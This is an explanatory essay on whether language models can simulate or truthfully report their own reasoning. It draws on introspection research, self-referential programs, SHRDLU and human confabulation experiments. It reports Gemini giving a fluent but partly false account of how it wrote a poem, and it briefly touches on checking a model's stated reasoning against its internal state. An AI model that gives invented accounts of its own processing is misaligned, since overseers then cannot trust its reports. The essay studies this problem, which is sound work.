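# Whether a machine its builders do not fully understand can simulate its own thought process

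## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Large language models are the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a user asks a chatbot how it arrived at an answer, it gives an orderly account of its thinking. Researchers are studying whether such accounts reflect the computation that produced the answer and, more broadly, whether a machine can model or rerun its own reasoning. The builders cannot answer these questions by consulting a design document, because they do not fully understand how their systems work.

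One such account appears in Comșa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). In late 2024 they asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini produced six lines in rhyming couplets, then listed six steps: brainstorming, imagery, sound, theme, rhyme and revision. It wrote that it had jotted down phrases, pictured the animals on the savanna and, during revision, "read the poem aloud several times" and adjusted the wording until it felt right.

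Gemini had no means of reading anything aloud. That version also didn't work through a hidden draft before answering, so it had nothing to revise. Other steps are harder to dismiss, because something in the program presumably represented the features of elephants before the word "trunks" appeared, and the rhyme in the opening couplet did help to cause the later rhymes. Comșa and Shanahan allow for this charitable reading but still reject the account, because a simpler explanation covers all six steps. Gemini learned from a vast body of human writing, which includes many people's descriptions of how they write, and its six steps read like another such description.

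For Gemini's description to count as a report and not a story, it would have had to be true. A lucky guess can also be true, so the process it described would also have had to be among the causes of the description. Even then, Gemini might have been no better placed to know about that process than a stranger who had only the poem.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which does simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output. Activations are the numbers produced at a given layer and position in the text, and they change with every input. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. They stay fixed after training, and a large model has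 billions or trillions of them.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. It produces a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the layers again. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is.

An algorithm, rather than a person, sets a language model's weights during training. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes it, the weights start at random values. The model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Developers then turn the model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as model replies and human judgements of which replies are better. Neither stage ordinarily checks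 whether the model's statements about its own activations are true.

A model's earlier output comes back to it as input, which affects every experiment on self-report. When a user asks "how did you get that?", the model's input includes the whole conversation, so it can reason about its own answer just as an outsider would. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a different model given the transcript would carry on as if it had taken part from the start. But while a model processes the latest token, its layers can also draw on activations from earlier positions in the text, so traces of the original computation may reach the reply without passing through any words. Much of the experimental work tries to distinguish self-reports that rely on these traces from those that the model could infer from the text alone.

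### What the builders know and what they do not

The builders wrote the architecture, so they know how many layers there are, what arithmetic each one does, and how training adjusts the weights. They can print out every weight, record every activation for any input, and overwrite an activation mid-computation to see how the output changes. Mark Crovella, a computer scientist at Boston University, told Urbain in *Inner workings of AI an enigma*, "Everything that happens inside the model is fully known to us." Neuroscientists do not have such complete knowledge of what happens inside a brain.

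The builders lack an account of which computation the weights carry out. Many different procedures would produce the same answers, and the weights are unlabelled numbers from which it is hard to tell which procedure is in use. A programmer who receives a large program as bare machine code, without the source or any comments, is in a similar position, except that somebody once wrote that program's source. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) that developers have much less power to design specific behaviours than in traditional software, and that "you're sort of growing it". In the same article, Google DeepMind says that its researchers hope to find "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state" when they look inside their models. While a laboratory still has to look for such discrepancies,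 it cannot assume that a model's account of itself is accurate.

Builders partly understand their models. Interpretability, the field that studies models from the inside, has identified some of the procedures models use to retrieve words from earlier in a sentence, work out a word's grammatical role or do simple arithmetic. Its findings also show why progress is slow. Quanta Magazine describes models that follow different procedures for slight variations of one task, for no apparent reason, and models in which several independent groups of components do the same job. In some experiments, when researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts changed their behaviour and took over its function. Even when there is strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers may still be able to change its knowledge of that concept by editing another place.

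When a model explains its reasoning, there is usually no complete description of that reasoning to check the explanation against. Whether the model can track its own states is a separate question, since people report their thoughts without knowing how neurons produce them.

### Three meanings of "simulate its own thought process"

In ordinary speech to simulate something is to imitate it. The technical sense is narrower. One process simulates another if there is a translation between them under which the steps agree. Write *f* for the rule that takes the original process from one state to the next, *g* for the rule that does the same for the simulator, and φ for the translation, which assigns a state of the original to each state *t* of the simulator. The simulation holds if

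φ(*g*(*t*)) = *f*(φ(*t*))

for every state *t* that comes up. In words: advance the simulator by a step and then translate, or translate and then advance the original, and the result is the same. (A simulator may need several of its own steps for one step of the original, in which case *g* stands for the whole batch.)

The choice of which states to compare sets the level of detail. A pocket calculator and a child doing long multiplication on paper match if we compare only the question and the answer, but not if we also compare the digits the child carries from column to column. A claim that a machine simulates its own thinking is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level. Requiring the simulation to reproduce every activation is a very strict standard, while requiring only the final answer would let any good outside predictor qualify. The interesting claims lie between these two,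 where the simulation has counterparts to the intermediate steps that matter to the answer.

Every process simulates itself just by running if the translation between the simulation and the process can leave everything unchanged. A useful definition of self-simulation must also exclude this trivial case. It should require the system to run the process that would produce its thought or answer, or one with the same relevant steps, and to use the result for something before acting on it.

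Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "If I told you to name a river, would the name have more than five letters?" The model could work out internally that it would say "Danube", count the letters and answer yes, without writing the river's name. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes self-simulation as computing the response the model would give and then reading off the property in question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) would reserve "self-simulation" and "self-modeling" for predicting one's own behaviour, and "introspection" for access to one's own internal states. The distinction is useful because a system might be able to do one but not the other.

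A system can also hold a model of its thought process, meaning information about how it works that it can consult without rerunning anything. A scheduling program with a table of how long its own routines take has a modest self-model. Lindsey mentions an example in a language model, where the mechanism that signals whether the model knows a given person or thing appears to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve the facts. The signal is about the model's own knowledge but can work without inspecting that knowledge.

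Describing a thought process requires only output that says how the system thinks, whatever produced that output. A system may rerun its reasoning without describing it. It may also describe its reasoning at length without rerunning it or using a self-model, as Gemini apparently did with the elephants. In people, this is called confabulation, which means giving a plausible and sincere-sounding account of one's reasons that does not come from the real causes.

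### The tests

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness only if the description meets four criteria.

The description must be accurate. Models often fail at this already, for instance by claiming knowledge that they lack.

The description must be grounded, which means that it depends causally on the state it describes. If the state had been different, the description would have been different too. Even a true description can fail this test. For example, a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design for such networks) because it learned that sentence in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

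The third criterion is internality, which requires the state to influence the description inside the network rather than through text the model has already written. A model sometimes recognises from its own odd replies that a user has tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. That inference is useful, but it does not meet the criterion because the model draws it from the text of the conversation, as any reader could.

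Finally, the description must derive from a metacognitive representation, an internal state that registers the fact about the model itself before or while the model produces the words. Lindsey explains why with a thought experiment. Researchers stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model starts with a natural opening, "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The sentence is true, and the stimulated state caused it by an internal path, but nothing in the network represented the thought as a thought until the word had appeared.

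The criteria are now used outside Anthropic's own work. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts all four. Its experimenters alter a model's activations at a position they choose without changing the visible text. They therefore know the right answer for every trial, the model can't infer it from the text, and they can measure accuracy by counting correct answers. Finding evidence for a metacognitive representation requires a separate, less direct analysis. Lindsey concedes that the original experiments, which planted a concept in a model's activations and asked what it noticed, do not demonstrate such representations directly.

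Singh and colleagues use two conditions from research on human metacognition. One of them, privileged access, requires the report to depend on internal states beyond what the input alone reveals. This is stricter than internality in one respect, because it treats the question, as well as the model's earlier answers, as a possible source of clues. It is also easy to check by training a simple classifier on the input alone. If the classifier does as well as the model, the task does not require access to internal states.

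Singh and colleagues' other condition, second-order computation, is close to Lindsey's metacognitive representation. It requires more than processing internal states, since every layer of a network operates on the activations of the layer before it. They compare it with programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A correct report does little to show that a network meets this condition. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold could detect tampering quite reliably without representing anything. To distinguish such a rule from a monitor, Singh and colleagues would look for a state that generalises across different kinds of abnormality, that other parts of the network use as information about the model's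 own processing, and that researchers can separate from the cue that triggers it. They offer no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. A verdict on this condition will therefore rest on accumulated evidence about the network's organisation and is unlikely to come from a single experiment.

The river question shows that an answer can meet one condition without the other. An outsider who sees only the question cannot tell which river the model would name, so a correct answer draws on privileged access. But the model can answer by thinking of a river and counting its letters, without forming the second-order thought that it is thinking.

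One invented example can serve for all six tests. Researchers ask a model which of two lakes is deeper and whether the choice was close. They can check the second answer against the probabilities the model gave the two names. The choice was close if those probabilities were nearly equal.

| Test | A report that passes | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model states that the choice was close, and it had given the names 51 and 49 per cent. | With the same split, the model states that the choice was easy. |
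| Grounding | Researchers alter the activations until the split is 95 to 5, and the statement changes to "easy". | Fine-tuning has left the model with a habit of calling every choice close. The statement happens to be true, and it stays the same when researchers alter the split. |
| Internality | The model states that the choice is close before it has written either name. | The model writes a page that swings from one lake to the other, and concludes from the page that the choice was close. |
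| Metacognitive representation | The network holds a pattern that stands for closeness itself, whichever two lakes are in question, and the statement draws on that pattern. | The user asks which lake the model has in mind, and a push towards the word "Baikal" completes the sentence "I am thinking of". |
| Privileged access | Both lakes are obscure. Another model with the same question and answer cannot tell whether the choice was close, and the model that chose can. | One is Lake Baikal and the other is a village pond. Anyone who sees the question knows that the choice was easy. |
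| Second-order computation | The network represents its own choice as close. The same state turns up with dates and spellings, prompts the model to check its answer, and stays absent when researchers fake the raw signal. | A weak signal for the chosen name directly raises the probability of the words "it was close", and the network contains no representation of the choice. |

### How high to set the bar

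People disagree about what introspection is, even in humans. Some philosophers and psychologists tie it closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Some of this disagreement carries over to the debate about machines, though most experimenters set consciousness aside and study only function.

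Comșa and Shanahan use a deliberately permissive definition, on which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call the definition lightweight because it doesn't rely on the idea that a mind is directly present to itself. It fits theories on which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about anyone else's, by applying a general understanding of minds to their own behavior. The elephant account fails even this test. But the definition admits a case that many would reject, in which a model writes a sentence and correctly judges from its style whether the model's temperature setting was high or low. The setting shaped the style and the style led to the judgment, so the causal chain is complete, even though it runs through a sentence that anybody can read. A more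 recent definition, from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau's *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), is about as permissive. It counts self-reports as introspective only if they are both faithful, meaning accurate, and grounded.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever. The bodily state caused the reading and the reading caused the statement, so the lightweight account has to call this introspection, which it plainly is not. Their stronger objection is practical. If a third party could reach the same verdict by the same method, asking the model is no different from asking an outside evaluator, and we lose the main reason for wanting introspective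 machines, which is that they might tell us what we cannot easily find out otherwise. They therefore count a process as introspection only if it reveals a system's internal states more reliably than any method available to an outsider with no inside knowledge, using the same amount of computation or less. When they repeated the sampling-temperature exercise, models did no better on their own sentences than on those of other models.

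Under this definition, whether a model introspects depends on which observer it is compared with. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) starts from the example of hunger, which you can feel directly but others have to infer from your face, your words or a measurement. For language models, the paper specifies an observer who knows only the input and output texts. An observer with more information can sometimes learn as much as the model reports. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned arbitrary preferences and reports them correctly. Someone who sees one conversation could never guess those preferences, but someone who can put thousands of choices to the model can calculate them. The definition's clause about computation still allows the model's access to count as privileged, since thousands of trials take far more computation than one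 answer. Because so much depends on the choice of observer, it is not surprising that a survey of the field, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), finds the evidence for privileged access mixed.

Some philosophical objections would stand even if the experiments gave positive results. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) treats functional self-modelling as consistent with a system that merely generates statistically coherent text conditioned on its internal state, while the human reader supplies the interpretation. This may be a good reason to doubt that a machine can mean what it says, but it is little reason to doubt the reports, because text that varies with the internal state it describes meets the grounding criterion.

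In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova goes further and argues that language models contain no subject that could introspect. Introspection takes time and yields self-knowledge, so it needs a subject that lasts. Even on the least demanding theories of personal identity, a subject lasts only if its earlier and later mental states are causally connected in the right way, for example through memories and persisting beliefs. Each step of a conversation with a chatbot is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre, and only a transcript, which the model processes again each time, links the steps. Zakharova compares a chatbot's first-person voice to a fictional character's diary, which can seem deeply introspective although the character does not exist.

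Zakharova anticipates the answer that a subject might exist for the length of a single forward pass, and adds another argument. When you feel hungry, you can be wrong about whether the feeling is hunger, but you can't mistake someone else's hunger for your own. A model that infers its temperature from a paragraph can make that kind of mistake, since the paragraph could have come from another model. This argument is convincing in the temperature case, and its conclusion is close to that of Song and colleagues. It is less convincing for a report that satisfies internality, where the information never passes through public text and belongs to the same computation that produces the report.

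The argument from the missing subject is harder to answer, but it concerns introspection and self-knowledge rather than simulation. Zakharova accepts that a system could report reliably on its internal states, with a verified causal link between those states and its reports, and would call this functional self-monitoring. The remaining disagreement is about whether self-monitoring counts as introspection or self-knowledge. Simulation requires neither of these, nor a subject. A program that works through its own next steps to find out what it would print has simulated itself at some level of detail.

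## Programs that contain a description of themselves

Turing (1950) listed things that critics said no machine would ever do, including falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and being the subject of its own thought. He answered the last objection by setting aside the word "thought". When a machine is solving the equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0, it is natural to call the equation its subject matter. In the same sense, Turing wrote, a machine "undoubtedly can be its own subject matter". It could help to write its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its structure.

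Later in the same article, Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. The teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict some of the pupil's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

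A machine can be its own subject matter in Turing's sense even if no one understands it. It needs a copy of its program, and copying a program takes no understanding. Without a copy, predicting what a program will do may be much harder. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Anyone with the program could find the answer by running it.

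### How a program obtains its own code

A program cannot contain a complete description of itself just by quoting its own text. The quotation is part of the program, so it would have to include a quotation of itself, which would have to include another, and so on. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) gives an example in Python, in which a print command wrapped around a program prints that program but not the print command. Adding a second print command around the first prints the first but not the second.

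The solution is to use one piece of text twice, as instructions and as material. It works in English too:

Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

A self-printing program outputs its own text. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) describes such programs as two halves that essentially print each other. The first half contains the text of the second and prints it. The second half takes that text, determines which program would have printed it, and so reconstructs the first half.

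The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick is completely general. Number all possible programs, and write φₑ for the function that program number *e* computes. Kleene's second recursion theorem, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, holds that for every total computable function *f* there is a program *e* such that

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

"Total computable" means that some program computes *f* and finishes on every input. The sign ≃ means that, on any input, the two programs either give the same answer or both give none. We can think of *f* as a mechanical rule for rewriting programs. For any such rule, at least one program behaves the same after the rewriting as before.

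To see what this has to do with self-description, take any computation *g*(*p*, *x*) that works on the text of a program *p* and an ordinary input *x*. Let the rewriting rule turn each program *p* into a new program that carries out the instruction "on input *x*, compute *g*(*p*, *x*)". By the theorem, some program *e* behaves like its own rewriting, so

φₑ(*x*) ≃ *g*(*e*, *x*)

Program *e* behaves as if it had been given its own text along with the input. A programmer can therefore include the line "obtain your own code" in any program, and there will be a way to carry it out. The program can then do whatever the programmer chooses with the code, such as print it, count its letters or run it.

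### A program that runs itself

Here is a program with six lines that works on a single number, *a*.

1. Set *a* to the input.
2. Double *a*.
3. Add 1 to *a*.
4. Obtain this program's own code.
5. In a separate part of memory, simulate that code on the same input for *n* steps.
6. Print the value of *a* in the simulation, and the line that comes next there.

Suppose the input is 5 and *n* is 3. The program computes 5, 10 and 11, obtains its own code and starts a simulated copy with the same input. The copy also computes 5, 10 and 11, then stops. The program prints that *a* is 11 and that line 4 comes next, which exactly describes its own state after its third step.

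With a larger *n*, the copy reaches line 5 and begins a simulation of its own. The nested simulations don't continue forever, because each level has less time than the one above it. Suppose that *n* is 1,000, lines 1 to 3 take one step each, obtaining the code takes seven steps, and simulating one step takes ten. The first copy uses 10 steps for preparation and the other 990 to simulate 99 steps of a second copy. The second copy also uses 10 steps for preparation, which leaves 89, enough to simulate eight steps of a third copy. The third copy finishes its arithmetic but stops while it is still obtaining its code, so there is no fourth. The original program finishes after slightly more than 10,000 steps, with a correct account of its state after step 1,000.

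So a program can simulate itself exactly even if its builders do not understand it. Doing so gives the program no privileged access to its own workings, because anyone with the code and the input can run the same simulation, including a builder who does not know what the code is for.

Such a simulation can also be wrong about the run in progress. Suppose a faulty circuit changes *a* from 11 to 12 in the original run, just after line 3. The simulated copy still reaches 11, so the program prints 11, which is now false. The printed statement depends on the code and the input but not on the state it describes, so it fails the grounding test. Rerunning the code shows what the program does when nothing interferes, but the program has to inspect its actual state or keep a record to report what happened in a particular run.

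### Where self-simulation stops

Some programs defeat any attempt at self-prediction. Consider a program *d* that obtains its own code, predicts its own answer to a yes-or-no question *q*, and then gives the opposite answer. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let *H*(*d*, *q*) be the prediction. Then

*d*(*q*) = 1 − *H*(*d*, *q*)

If the prediction were correct, *H*(*d*, *q*) would equal *d*(*q*), so *d*(*q*) would equal 1 − *d*(*q*), which is impossible for either 0 or 1. The prediction is therefore wrong or never arrives, whatever method the program uses. If the program simulates all of itself until it gets an answer, the prediction never arrives, because each copy waits for the copy inside it and there is no limit on the number of steps. A user can put a chatbot in much the same position by asking "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" and insisting on a one-word reply.

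Turing discussed a related problem, in which an interrogator describes one machine to another and asks whether the described machine will ever answer "yes" to any question. If the two machines are related in a certain simple way, the reply is wrong or never comes. Some people took this kind of result to show that the human mind has a power that machines lack. Turing objected that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. A person who resolves to do the opposite of whatever they predict can't correctly predict their own action either.

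*Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (Sung, 2026) considers a machine that must stop after *T* steps. Such a machine cannot in general determine whether it halts within *T* steps, because simulating its own run that far takes *T* steps and reporting the result takes at least one more. This argument assumes there is no shortcut to the answer, though many programs have one. If a program's only instruction is "stop", for example, reading it is enough. But even a predictor that uses shortcuts can fail on a program that waits for the prediction and then does the opposite. Sung extends the point about overhead to any device with fixed resources, such as a circuit of fixed depth. One forward pass of a language model is such a circuit, so it cannot in general contain a full simulation of itself and still have a layer left in which to use the result.

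A machine that simulates every one of its own steps, including the steps of simulating, never catches up with its current step. If preparation takes *k* steps and each simulated step takes *c* real ones, then after *t* real steps the simulation has reached step (*t* − *k*)/*c*. The simulation would stay *k* steps behind even if *c* were 1, and if *c* is 10 it keeps falling further behind.

Memory also limits a machine's description of itself. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so a copy that can distinguish all of them needs *m* bits. The copy would fill the entire memory, leaving no room for instructions that use it or for any other information. Compression can shorten the copy for some states, such as one that is almost all zeros, but not for every state, because there are fewer than 2ᵐ strings shorter than *m* bits.

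A great deal is possible within these limits. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, asks whether a computer could simulate the entire universe that contains it. He assumes a universe whose future a computer can calculate, and in which someone can build a general-purpose computer with memory that they can always extend. He does not claim that our universe meets these conditions. Let *w* be the starting state of everything outside the computer, and let *g* give the state of the whole universe at a later time Δ*t*. The recursion theorem then supplies a program *n*\* such that

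*T*ⁿ\*(*w*) = *g*(Δ*t*, *w*, *n*\*)

The left side is the computer's output when it runs *n*\*, and the right side is the state, at time Δ*t*, of a universe in which the computer is running *n*\*. The output therefore includes the computer partway through its own calculation.

The computer has to produce its output later than Δ*t*. If it held the finished answer at Δ*t*, its memory would contain a description of both its surroundings and that same memory, so the memory would have to be longer than itself. Wolpert argues that the computer could not avoid this by storing a short program that generates the endlessly nested description, because no program could finish unpacking it.

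Wolpert also considers computers that satisfy the definition in unintended ways. One stays blank until Δ*t* and then copies down the state of its surroundings, which is observation rather than simulation. He excludes this case by cutting the computer off from its surroundings early in the run. Another computer satisfies the definition even with this restriction. It only counts until Δ*t*, so its own state at that moment is simple enough to describe exactly, and afterwards it works out what state its surroundings were in at Δ*t*.

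A complete self-simulation always finishes too late to help a program decide what to do next, but a partial one can finish in time. A chess program that normally looks twelve moves ahead can first run its own code looking only four moves ahead. This trial run generates, scores and compares moves in the same way as the full search, but takes a small fraction of the time and memory. Its result is a good but fallible guide to the move the full search will choose.

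A program can also simulate itself doing a task without simulating the process of prediction. To predict which river it would name, a chatbot needs to simulate only naming a river, not answering a question about how it would name one. Wolpert does not count this as simulating one's actual behaviour, because a machine that runs a copy of itself on a different input computes what it would do in another situation. But we often want to know about that other situation, as when researchers ask language models to predict their own answers. The contrary program is no obstacle here, since making the prediction doesn't affect the predicted answer.

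### SHRDLU's reasons

A program that records its reasoning can explain it later without rerunning it. Winograd (1971) described such a program, now known as SHRDLU, in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*. It took commands and questions in typed English and used a simulated hand to move toy blocks and pyramids around a simulated table. Winograd credited it with "a simple model of its own mentality".

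In Winograd's sample dialogue, the user asks for a stack made of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. SHRDLU puts a large green cube on the large red block, then moves a green pyramid off the small red cube so that it can put that cube on top. Later the user asks when it picked up the pyramid, and SHRDLU replies that it was while building the stack. When the user asks why, it answers "to get rid of it", and when the user asks why it did that, "to clean off the red cube". Asked why twice more, SHRDLU answers that it cleaned off the red cube to put it on the green cube, and that it did this to build the stack. It says it built the stack "because you asked me to".

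These answers come from a record that SHRDLU made as it worked. Each kind of task had its own procedure, which called other procedures for subtasks. The procedure for grasping a block, for example, called one that cleared the top of the block, and that one called another to remove whatever was there. When one of the more important procedures began, it recorded the time and marked itself as the reason for any goals it then set. When it ended, it stored an event with a name, the goal, the start and end times, and the reason, which was the nearest goal above it that SHRDLU was also recording. A command from the user had a special symbol as its reason. To answer "why?", SHRDLU found the event, looked up its reason and turned that goal into an English phrase.

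The answers were true by construction, because SHRDLU named the goal whose procedure had started the action. If the user had told SHRDLU to get rid of the pyramid, the same hand movement would have had a different recorded reason, and so a different answer. This meets the grounding test. It also meets internality, since the reason came from the stored events and not from the conversation on the screen. In a modest way, SHRDLU even had second-order representations, because the events represented its own goals, and the routines for "why", "when" and "how" questions all used those events.

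Winograd could check any answer by printing the events and comparing them with the procedures he had written. A mistake in the code that stored the reasons could have made the answers false, but he could have found it by reading that code. A user who saw only the moving hand could not always have told what a movement was for, but Winograd could. SHRDLU therefore had privileged access relative to the user but not to its builder.

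The record also protected SHRDLU against leading questions. When the user asked why it had dropped the largest block, which it had not done, SHRDLU found no such event in the record and replied that it couldn't explain "a non-existent event". A program that produced plausible reasons without consulting a record could invent a reason for something it never did.

SHRDLU did not record individual hand movements, and it often had to deduce from having put an object down that it had picked it up. It planned each action before moving anything and dropped moves that led to dead ends, so its explanations described the plan it carried out, not the search that produced it. It also could not analyse its own procedures. When someone asked how it had achieved one of its lowest-level goals, it could reply only that it couldn't analyse how. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid,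 SHRDLU replied that it didn't know, then tried to stack two pyramids and failed. Winograd comments that there was no easy way to tell without examining the robot's programs. The six-line program can read its own code, which SHRDLU could not do, but it keeps no record of its actions.

SHRDLU's explanations were reliable because one person had designed both the reasoning and the reporting, whereas nobody designs either in a language model.

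Turing had suggested another way to check a machine's knowledge of its own work. Geoffrey Jefferson, a British neurosurgeon, had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of real emotion and "know that it had written it". Turing proposed questioning the machine about its sonnet as an examiner questions a student, for instance by asking whether "a spring day" would have done as well as "a summer's day". He thought few people would dismiss sustained good answers as an easy trick. As a check on self-reports, however, this test can pass a fluent machine whose account is false and fail a machine that reports accurately but can't hold such a conversation. Gemini's account of its elephant poem was sensible but partly false, while SHRDLU gave the real reason for moving the pyramid but could not have discussed a sonnet.

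### Whether simulated thinking is thinking

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues that no program thinks merely by running, however good its answers. He imagines a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for replying to Chinese messages by matching the shapes of the characters. The replies may satisfy a Chinese speaker outside, but the person in the room understands neither the messages nor the replies. Since this person does everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concludes that running the program can't be enough for understanding. He compares simulated thought to a simulated fire, which doesn't burn anything down, and argues that a machine that really understood would need causal powers equal to those of the brain. He names SHRDLU among the programs to which the argument applies.

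Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and notes. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in their head and still not understand Chinese. The critics can reply that a person may carry out a process without knowing everything it amounts to, and the dispute continues.

A simulated fire doesn't burn anything, because burning is a chemical process that the simulation doesn't reproduce. But when a laptop simulates a pocket calculator and displays 56 as the product of 7 and 8, it has really multiplied the numbers, because simulating a computation step by step is a way of carrying it out. Whether the same is true of thought depends on whether thought is a computation, which Searle denies.

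Searle's objection is a reason to hesitate over the word "thought" in "simulate its own thought process", but it gives no reason to doubt that the simulation can be accurate. His argument is about the difference between a brain and a program, and in self-simulation the original and the simulation are both programs, running on the same hardware with the same causal powers. If SHRDLU's planning was not thinking, a rerun of it would not be thinking either, but it would still reproduce the steps that led to the stack of blocks.

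## People, who report their thoughts without understanding their brains

People explain their own thinking every day without knowing what their neurons were doing. Winograd could check SHRDLU's explanations against procedures he had written, but nobody wrote the procedures in a brain, so psychologists check people's explanations indirectly. They arrange a situation so that they know at least one thing that influenced a person's behaviour, and then ask the person for reasons.

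### Reasons for choosing between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment disguised as a consumer survey. Interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, possibly because shoppers wait to choose until they have seen the later items in a row. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no.

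Nisbett and Wilson think that people who give such reasons look for something that would plausibly cause a decision of that kind, rather than recalling how they decided. The knit or sheerness of a stocking sounds like a reason to prefer it, unlike its place on a table.

On this theory, people will often be right. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting them will correctly name the blow as the cause, because it is the obvious one. Accuracy alone can't show that a person has looked inward, so Nisbett and Wilson also ask whether an outsider could have given the same answer.

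Nisbett and Bellows tested this. They gave women a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre, and varied five details from reader to reader, such as whether the applicant had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and stated how much each detail had influenced each rating. The experimenters measured each detail's true average effect by comparing readers who had seen it with readers who had not. Another group, who never saw the file, guessed from one-line descriptions how such details would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

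| Rating | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers correctly reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, a trait for which the culture has clear rules about what should count. But the outsiders were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98, so the readers' accuracy was not evidence of privileged access. Both groups were wrong about the other ratings, in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess, which is close to the standard Song and colleagues later set for language models.

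Nisbett and Wilson point out several limits of these results. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also accept that people might do better if interrupted in the middle of a decision. Critics have since objected to the statistics, and one reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

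*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the philosophical objection that the questions in the stocking experiment were about the causes of a decision, not the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately report that the right-hand pair came to seem finer, and be wrong only about what made it seem so. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how an answer came about, because that is a question about causes.

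### Reasons for a choice the person did not make

Position affected which stockings people chose as a group, but this doesn't establish that it affected any particular person. Some of those who chose the right-hand pair might have chosen it wherever it lay, so their denials that position influenced them may have been true. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show that a particular person's report was false.

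An experimenter showed each of 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some rounds, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of these rounds, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the 354 switches at once, and no more than 26 per cent when every later sign of detection was counted. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others.

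Some participants mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. These answers fail the grounding test because the reasons changed with the photograph even though the original choice had not changed. Other answers fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. In these cases, the original choice still had some influence on the explanation.

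People who say nothing when their choice is switched may still have noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, December 2025) reports an experiment in which 41 people chose between colour photographs on a screen and the computer switched eight of their thirty choices. Participants reported 56 per cent of the switches as they happened, and correctly picked out 84 per cent after the experimenters explained the trick. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened after switches they had not reported at the time. Of the ten people who never mentioned a switch during the task, nine later said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for those pictures anyway.

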